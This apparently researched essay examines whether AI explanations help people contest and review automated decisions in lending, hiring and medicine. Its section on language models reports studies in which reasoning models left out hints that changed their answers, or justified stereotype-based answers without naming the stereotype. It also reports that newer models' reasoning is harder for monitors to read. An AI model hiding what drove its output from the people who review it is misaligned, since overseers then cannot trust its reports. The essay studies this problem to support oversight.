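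Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In their example, a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change may report only the year of experience, which is true but leaves out the fact that would let Kenji challenge the decision.

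A counterfactual may also hold for one exact set of inputs and fail for similar ones. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would secure the loan. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. She assumes that the advice still holds when she is two years older, and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. Neither assumption is safe with a random forest, because its boundary between approval and refusal can be jagged. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no region of stability around it, or around the original application, gives no reliable information about how the model behaves.

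They propose that providers attach an "explanation card" stating what a reader may conclude. One card, for a small decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the result. The card for SHAP shows how far the prediction moves when an input changes, so a reader can see when the SHAP values are a poor guide. In the loan example, it would show the officer that removing either problem takes off 40 points. Such cards shift work from the reader to the provider, who knows the model, but the reader then depends on the provider to calculate the limits properly and disclose them.

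### When methods disagree

An analyst who runs several explanation methods on the same output may get different explanations. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and compared six popular methods. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how they ranked, and whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. The data scientists had no principled way to settle these conflicts and tended to rely on personal rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

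Explanations can disagree even when neither method is faulty. In the loan example, the shares of 25 and 40 measure different things. But an officer who sees only the numbers cannot tell what each one measures, and an auditor who compares two reports may mistake a difference in settings for a fault in the model.

This freedom of choice matters most when the supplier and the reader of an explanation have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is often the case in law. A company facing a complaint can choose the method, its settings and the reference, and the complainant usually has no accepted right answer to prove the choice wrong. An outsider needs access to the model to check the explanation, but anyone with that access can test the model directly, for instance for discrimination, and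 needs the explanation less. Providers can also deliberately shape explanations to mislead.

Huang and Grote accept that applicants and decision-makers are adversaries, and conclude that applicants should choose the counterfactuals. Each applicant would put a limited number of queries to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Kenji could then ask directly about race. The limit protects privacy and trade secrets, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. But an applicant with only a few queries may ask the wrong questions.

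Freiesleben and colleagues start instead from the interests that a bank and an applicant share. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so an applicant who can show that she will repay should be able to persuade it. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave open who should supply the evidence in those cases. A bank's interests partly match the applicant's and partly conflict with them. It loses business when it refuses a good customer, but it may lose more by reopening thousands of small cases or by admitting that its model discriminates.

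### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that these problems are a reason to stop using black boxes in important decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If a simple stand-in agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a reader cannot trust it in the other 10% and cannot tell which cases those are.

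Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that when data has meaningful columns, such as income and number of previous loans, careful analysts can often build an interpretable model that performs about as well as an uninterpretable one. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which necessarily matches what the model did.

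The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler formula. It applies less well to counterfactuals, since "You would have been approved with less debt" can be true even though it describes very little of the model. SHAP values also add up exactly to the difference between the model's prediction and its baseline. Their main weakness is that readers draw conclusions from them that don't follow. Günther and colleagues offer the cards as a practical remedy that lets banks keep complex models.

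Huang and Grote describe another reply, that users needn't understand how a model works because its reliability depends on its record on new cases. Defenders of this view treat explanations as a check for obvious faults. This is reasonable for a validator deciding whether to approve a model, but it gives little help to a loan officer reviewing one application, because a model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong about that applicant.

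Interpretable models would also solve only part of the problem. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a formula specialists can read may mean nothing to a customer. Interpretability also guarantees only that the explanation matches what the model did. If a scorecard has one wrong entry, the officer can see exactly how it led to the wrong total, but must look outside the scorecard to discover that the entry is wrong.

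### What a faithful explanation can prove about an error

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a reviewer may conclude when a faithful explanation contradicts common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. This looks like a mistake in the model, but the model may still be right about her.

They distinguish two ways a bank can be wrong to refuse a loan. The first is that the applicant would have repaid it, which nobody can know when the bank decides. The second is that the true probability that she defaults, given everything in her file, is below the bank's cut-off. They prove that three common methods cannot show that a particular refusal was wrong even in the second sense.

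A reviewer using counterfactuals relies on the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. If the bank refused one applicant but would approve an almost identical one, and no good reason separates them, one decision is mistaken, though it may be the approval. Sometimes a good reason does separate them, as with a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who apply for the same loan.

LIME supports a weaker conclusion. If a coefficient has the wrong sign and the linear formula fits well enough, the model's probability estimate must be wrong for someone with similar inputs. The decision about that person may still be right, because the error may be too small to move the score across the cut-off.

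The third method, Anchors, looks for a set of conditions under which the decision almost never changes. It might find that the model refuses nearly all similar applicants who have high debt and a short job history. If the officer is certain that a high salary is sufficient for approval, and enough of these applicants have one, the model must be wrongly refusing some of them, though again the applicant on her screen may not be among them.

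All three proofs assume that the reviewer's intuition is sound. If it isn't, the conflict doesn't prove that the model made an error. Even a proven error about someone similar to the applicant is a weak signal, since most models make some errors. The theorems don't cover SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that one SHAP variant could do better, because it relies heavily on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant.

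They recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. A bank could train 100 models on the same data in the same way, varying only choices that have no right answer, such as the random starting point. Suppose 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right for her data, at least 30 models get it wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The bank can calculate this minimum without using any model explanations, though it has to train and check the extra models.

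Another ground is incorrect data. The applicant should be able to see the values that the bank used and rerun the model with the correct ones. In the loan example, an officer who corrects the income and reruns the model gets a score of 30, whereas the SHAP values implied 45. The last ground is evidence that was not in the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better job. Considering additional relevant evidence should reduce errors on average, but the bank has no model that includes the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

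Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision. Huang and Grote ask only what would justify reopening one, which is a lower standard, so they view explanations somewhat more favourably. An explanation can give an officer good reason to reopen a case even if it doesn't justify changing the result.

By this lower standard, a counterfactual's usefulness depends on what caused the error. Counterfactuals work best for discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race turns a rejection into an interview, he has a strong case for a review. But someone has to test the right change. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations of characteristics to change and check.

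Counterfactuals are less useful when a sound general pattern doesn't fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. A reader given the statement "if you were not vegan, the model would not have predicted fatigue" would spot the mistake only if they knew about diet, iron and the disorder.

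Counterfactual explanations are least useful for errors in the data. A bank refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. The counterfactual could help her spot the mistake only if it happened to mention the ratio, which she can work out for herself. Huang and Grote think the bank should simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Their analysis assumes that software decides alone. If a loan officer makes the final decision, Aisha would also need to know how the officer used the model's recommendation, which she cannot learn from an explanation of the model.

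### Should the law ask for justification instead?

Górski argues that technical explanations of credit scores often create a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use. A lender might tell her that income carries 50% of the weight across all customers, when credit history determined the outcome in her case.

Górski's legal argument is based on the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) lets consumers ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The duty applies whenever automated processing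 is "involved", so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer review each refusal, as it might under the GDPR. In Górski's view, this right replaces Article 86 of the AI Act in credit scoring.

Górski wants lawyers to read "explanation" broadly enough to include a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Parties expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired or what mood she was in. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than say that the expert gave an opinion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should meet the same standard.

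A justification would help with the second failure, because the officer who writes it has to compare the outcome with the facts and the lending rules. But it could make the first failure worse, because an officer can write a respectable defence of a refusal that the model produced for a bad reason, and the defence may hide that reason. A justification alone would not satisfy the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires an account of what the agency "actually applied". Górski wants the law to require both.

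*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares what current explanation methods can deliver with the legal requirements in data protection, product safety and liability, and fiduciary duties. It concludes that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet those needs, most of all for correctness and for estimates of how certain an explanation is. According to SmarterArticles, a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so.

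A legal expert grouped the AI Act's explanation duties into broader requirements, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those requirements. Such a ranking can help a provider choose a method, but it cannot certify an explanation. Günther and colleagues show that the same method can be informative about one model and useless for another.

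### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model's rationale reads like an argument, so it may appear to meet Górski's demand for justification. Researchers can test whether it is also faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually did, usually by changing something and checking the effect on the output.

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched cases in which it does. A bank could run the same test by adding a branch manager's remark in favour of refusal to a loan file. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal but the rationale discusses only debt, it is unfaithful.

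*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports such tests on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most of these cases, a reader of the reasoning would have missed something that changed the answer. The test detects only omissions, and a rationale that mentions the hint may still misreport other influences.

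Another test is to alter the written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found with this approach that faithfulness varied by task and often declined in larger models, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026). Veldanda also cites work by Turpin and colleagues, in which models gave answers based on social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype.

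Veldanda's own study, from May 2026, examines whether models justify the same decision equally well for different people. It uses 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in a detail, usually a name, that signals the person's gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, explained the decision in both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

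The explanations within a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, but in half of the pairs the difference was 13.5 words or less. The average difference varied widely by model, at 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Explanations for people with Muslim names were 14 words shorter than those for people with Christian names and contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. For racial minorities, the average difference was only about two words.

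Differences of all eight kinds that Veldanda measured were statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. The main test checked only whether the typical difference was above zero, regardless of which group did better. Almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the answer, so comparing two names from the same group might well have produced significant differences too. Comparisons that account for which group did better are more informative, but the one for religion uses only eight scenarios. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone with equal care, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone in the two models Veldanda tested.

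Each prompt in the study stated the outcome, so the models gave reasons for decisions they hadn't made. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite outcome in the same scenario, and lost only four of these answers to technical errors. A fluent rationale therefore gives reviewers poor evidence that a decision is right, because a model can write one for either a refusal or an approval.

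### Reading the model's internal activity

Newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This change makes written reasoning a worse guide to what the model did. Lindsey also cited OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates that Chen and colleagues measured in 2025 may therefore not hold for current models.

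Anthropic's researchers are developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, so that investigators do not have to rely on the model's own account. One of them, the J-lens, reads out concepts that a model represents between its input and its output. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They call the result preliminary, and part of the improvement comes from filtering out spurious words that the lens produces.

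Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on similar tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a language model over the internet usually doesn't have. Its loan officers see the rationale and the file, and of the two, only the file can show whether the applicant really missed the payments.

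## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

A reviewer can correct a model's mistakes, but she can also overturn outputs that were right. Whether she leaves fewer errors than she found depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (e), her catch rate (h) and her false override rate (f). She corrects a share e × h of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − e) × f, so review reduces errors only if

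e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A loan officer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, or 20, and wrongly changes 3% of the 950 right ones, or about 28. Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to about 58. She has some skill, since she is about 13 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but there are 19 times as many right decisions. At the same catch rate, her review would reduce errors only if she wrongly changed less than about 2.1% of the right decisions.

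The formula treats all errors as equally serious. In this example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the officer corrects did at least 1.43 times as much harm as each error she adds. The formula also assumes that a decision has only two outcomes, but a doctor who rejects the wrong drug may then choose another wrong drug.

An explanation can help by raising the catch rate or lowering the false override rate, but the two rates often rise and fall together. Suppose an explanation makes the officer more trusting, so that she corrects only 25% of the wrong decisions and spoils only 1% of the right ones. The bank then ends up with 47 errors instead of 58 because she interferes less, even though she now misses three-quarters of the mistakes. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make an explanation seem helpful when it has made reviewers worse at catching errors.

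### Professionals given wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine learning model. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and one in three was wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1).

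The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with advice. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667. Correct advice did not help them significantly, and wrong advice lowered their average to 0.299.

Some recommendations came with an explanation. One kind listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, much as a feature attribution would. Another gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes.

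| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, placebo explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Of the four kinds of wrong recommendation, only the one explained with the patient's features led to significantly worse choices than no recommendation. This doesn't show that the explanation made the wrong advice more harmful, because the margins of error for 0.262 and 0.298 overlap widely. The safer conclusion is that the explanation gave clinicians no protection. Wrong advice didn't make them noticeably less confident either.

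Wrong suggestions can do much more damage than this. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system that suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but some later ones were wrong. According to Inside Precision Medicine, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%.

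The inexperienced readers had some reason to defer to the system. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* notes that they typically rated its accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Low self-confidence less plausibly explains why the very experienced readers' accuracy also fell sharply.

A newer study in the journal *Radiology* recorded where radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there, the radiologists fixed their eyes on the image less often and for less time. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. This is a clear case of automation bias, because the readers searched less instead of searching and reaching the wrong conclusion. To help such readers, an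 explanation has to get them to look at the image again.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

Before 2020, several experiments reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

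Bansal and colleagues studied 1,626 crowd workers, using an AI whose accuracy matched theirs. The workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Those with the AI's help saw its answer and stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words. For LSAT questions, it was a written argument for an answer.

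On the beer reviews, participants alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. With the AI's answer and confidence, participants were right 89% of the time. With an explanation as well, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either. Explanations written by human experts did no better, so poor explanation software can't be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

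Although the average was unchanged, in the beer and LSAT tasks an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of comments about how people had used the AI. Of the participants who had seen explanations, 138 mentioned using them, but only 17 had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 had used the highlighted words to read faster.

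*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested model-written explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy, but they made people rely more on the AI. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so an auditor can't assume that reviewers who spend more time on each case are checking more carefully.

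*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar shift among doctors. It compares 736 answers that physicians gave to medical cases, first unaided and then with a language model. Physicians who were wrong at first switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right. Those who were right at first resisted the model's wrong answer 65% of the time.

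The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported its answer. This made a large difference to what they did next.

| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

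The supporting sources were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the whole difference. A wrong answer for which the model can find a supporting source is probably more plausible to begin with. But these physicians had looked at the evidence, as a conscientious reviewer should, and still gave up a correct answer 65% of the time.

If the sources did cause the difference, their value would depend on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician. If the model is right in half of those disagreements, physicians would end up with the right answer 56% of the time with a supporting source and 63% of the time without one. If it is right in 90% of them, physicians would be right 73% of the time with a source and 40% without. Sources would improve physicians' accuracy only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements. The same tendency to be persuaded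 can make physicians more accurate overall but less able to catch the model's mistakes.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

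Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and neither did the type of participant. Which partner performed better alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, or 270 errors in every 1,000 cases. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so relying on them instead of the AI alone would have raised the errors to 310. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which would have cut the errors to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when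 to trust the AI.

An earlier meta-analysis (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) looked specifically at explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites its conclusion that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone.

These averages combine studies of people as different as crowd workers judging hotel reviews and doctors reading scans, and the results varied widely. Explanations could help in some settings and harm in others even when the average shows no effect.

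### Why an explanation may not lead to a check

Explanations were supposed to counteract automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong, but they often don't. One theory is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they check its output less carefully. The results for physicians, supporting sources and persuasive explanations fit this theory, but the placebo result in the antidepressant study does not. If any explanation were enough to create trust, the placebo explanation should have made wrong advice more harmful, yet clinicians who saw it did no worse than those who saw no explanation. The content of an explanation seems to matter as well.

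*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. An explanation gives them no new reason to check if it saves them no effort. With a reading question, for example, reading an AI's argument and testing it against the text takes about as much effort as answering the question alone.

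Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted route as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is quick. When the researchers gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), checking became tedious and the benefit disappeared. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the line changed colour after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. People also caught more errors when each correct answer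 earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This account is more hopeful than one that blames human psychology, because an organisation can change both the effort of checking and the reward for it. But in the maze, anyone who follows the highlighted route to the end knows whether the AI is right, and most decisions can't be checked that way. A SHAP value doesn't show whether the AI's answer is right. The loan officer can read "missed payments: 3 points" in a second, but to find out whether the refusal is right she still has to open the payment records, and perhaps judge how much missed payments ought to count.

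Vasconcelos and colleagues also made every explanation faithful to the AI's supposed error. In practice, post hoc explanations can be wrong about what a model did, so a reviewer may end up checking reasoning that the model never used.

### What the more successful experiments have in common

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the value of AI support depends on the task. Its first study revealed an AI's prediction and its explanation in stages to separate their effects. The paper recommends judging such support by how well people recover from the AI's errors, not only by how confident they feel. The highlighted routes in the largest mazes succeeded by that measure.

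Bansal and colleagues also reported a partial success with book reviews, where explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge. One participant described following the AI for a few rounds, getting two answers wrong, and then reading every review carefully.

In the mazes and the book reviews, participants had enough information to work out the right answer. The explanation could direct them to the relevant part of the material, and they could then check whether the explanation was correct. The participant who stopped following the AI also had feedback, which let people learn when the AI was unreliable.

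*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled to examine the role of feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they did clearly worse than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the interval around that estimate includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

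Explanations may become useful once feedback lets people learn which ones go with wrong answers. A loan officer who hears that five refusals based mainly on "short credit history" were mistakes will check the sixth more carefully. But only 24 results in the collection came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped their participants.

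### Bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment

The experiment closest to the work of a compliance reviewer comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination in lending and hiring. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in detail.

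The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received money and chose how much to send back, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left both out.

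Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. About a third had no AI. The rest saw a grade for each applicant from one of the models, with LIME explanations shown as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. Under the generic model, a man might have two plus signs next to his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers also told these participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

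The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. An explanation had shown them in plain terms a factor that employers and lenders may not lawfully use, but the factor still influenced their choices.

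Participants didn't defer to the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, and as a group they earned no more with it than without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than as victims of automation bias. Participants also followed their own preferences, such as for applicants from their own country, about as much with the AI as without it.

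In the formula's terms, these reviewers had a high false override rate, and their overrides were not concentrated on the model's errors. Reviewers can therefore disagree with a system often without catching its errors. Similarly, clinicians in the antidepressant study ignored most of the good advice, and the bad advice still did harm.

The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or harmed, because nobody saw the AI's grades without them. Its tasks were also crude substitutes for real hiring and lending decisions. Participants who discussed the study afterwards found the set-up relevant to their work but criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. They also doubted that an AI could rate an interview, which may be one reason they disregarded its grades.

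### From the laboratory to the loan officer

Trained professionals also failed to filter out wrong advice in the antidepressant, mammography and lending studies, which partly answers critics' frequent objection that the crowd workers in such experiments have little at stake and no expertise. But none of these professionals faced a real patient or customer. Real consequences might make them check more, as the higher bonus did in the maze tasks, or make them more reluctant to depart from the system's advice.

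The AI's errors were also far more common in the experiments than they may be at work, so in this respect the experiments probably make review look better than it is. The AI was wrong on a third of the antidepressant cases, a fifth of the mazes and about a sixth of the beer reviews. A loan officer might see one wrong refusal in a hundred. She would have less reason to stay alert, and each careless override would be more likely to reverse a correct decision.

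The experiments may make human review look worse than it is in one respect, because participants usually had the same information as the AI. In the Joint Research Centre's study, researchers deliberately limited the models to characteristics the professionals could see. Few of the experiments tested whether reviewers catch wrong data by looking beyond the model's inputs, as a loan officer can.

Berger and colleagues cite a more fundamental criticism by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many experiments give participants no way to identify the correct answer. Even a perfectly rational participant would fail, so blaming human bias would be unfair. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about human nature from such experiments, but it is less reassuring for a bank, because its loan officers often can't identify the correct answer either when the record is accurate and the model has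 misjudged the risk.

The officer also gets little of the feedback that seems to make explanations useful, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The experiments without feedback, where explanations had the worst results, are therefore more relevant to her job.

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

The better the model, the harder it is for review to reduce errors. The table applies the loan officer's 40% catch rate and 3% false override rate from the start of this section to 1,000 decisions by models of different quality.

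| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review | Highest false override rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 | 10% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 0.4% |

The same officer removes more than a quarter of the errors when she reviews a weak model's decisions, but more than triples the errors when she reviews a strong model's. To avoid increasing the strong model's total errors, she could overturn no more than four correct decisions in a thousand.

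Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Bansal and colleagues point out that when an AI is much more accurate than a person, the person is more likely to be wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, and so has little chance of noticing its mistakes. As a model improves, it also tends to stop making the blunders an attentive reader would spot, and the remaining errors may be subtle.

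Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination of people and AI gained more over people working alone when the AI was the better partner (g = 0.74). The losses they found were relative to the AI working alone. A hospital that gives its doctors a better model can therefore expect better decisions than before, even if it would have made fewer mistakes by following the model every time. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", goes further than the data when it takes these results to mean that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

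For a regulator, the value of human review depends on what the law would otherwise allow. A person with a good model usually decides better than a person alone. But where the model could legally decide alone, as under US credit law, a reviewer is worth adding only if she catches more errors than she introduces or does something else that matters, such as hearing an applicant's objections.

Vaccaro and colleagues' data end in mid-2023, and models have improved greatly since then. In more decisions, the model now assesses the information it receives better than the reviewer does. But a better model can still receive wrong information. If 4 of the strong model's 10 errors came from wrong entries in the credit file, an officer who changed a decision only after finding such an entry could correct up to 4 errors and add almost none. She would need the applicant's records more than an explanation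 of how the model weighed them.

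## What happens to review inside organisations?

Participants in an experiment usually have one case and time to think about it, whereas reviewers at work have a queue of cases, a manager and a personal record of their decisions. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish job centres, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's mental limits and neglected these working conditions. It attributes the quality of review to policy, the organisation, the reviewers' professional norms and the technology.

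Four systems illustrate these pressures: Poland's profiling of job seekers, Spain's VioGén tool for domestic violence cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the US insurer Cigna's bulk denial of claims. None of them used machine learning, so their failures didn't come from models too complex to understand.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It put about 30% in the third profile, for people with serious difficulties. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that local offices had little to offer this group.

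The profile came from 24 questions. The software filled in eight of the answers from existing records, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor asked the job seeker the other questions and ticked standard answers. A formula then turned the answers into points and compared the totals with cut-offs. The counsellor could see her own ticks and the resulting profile but not the formula, so she had no explanation to check.

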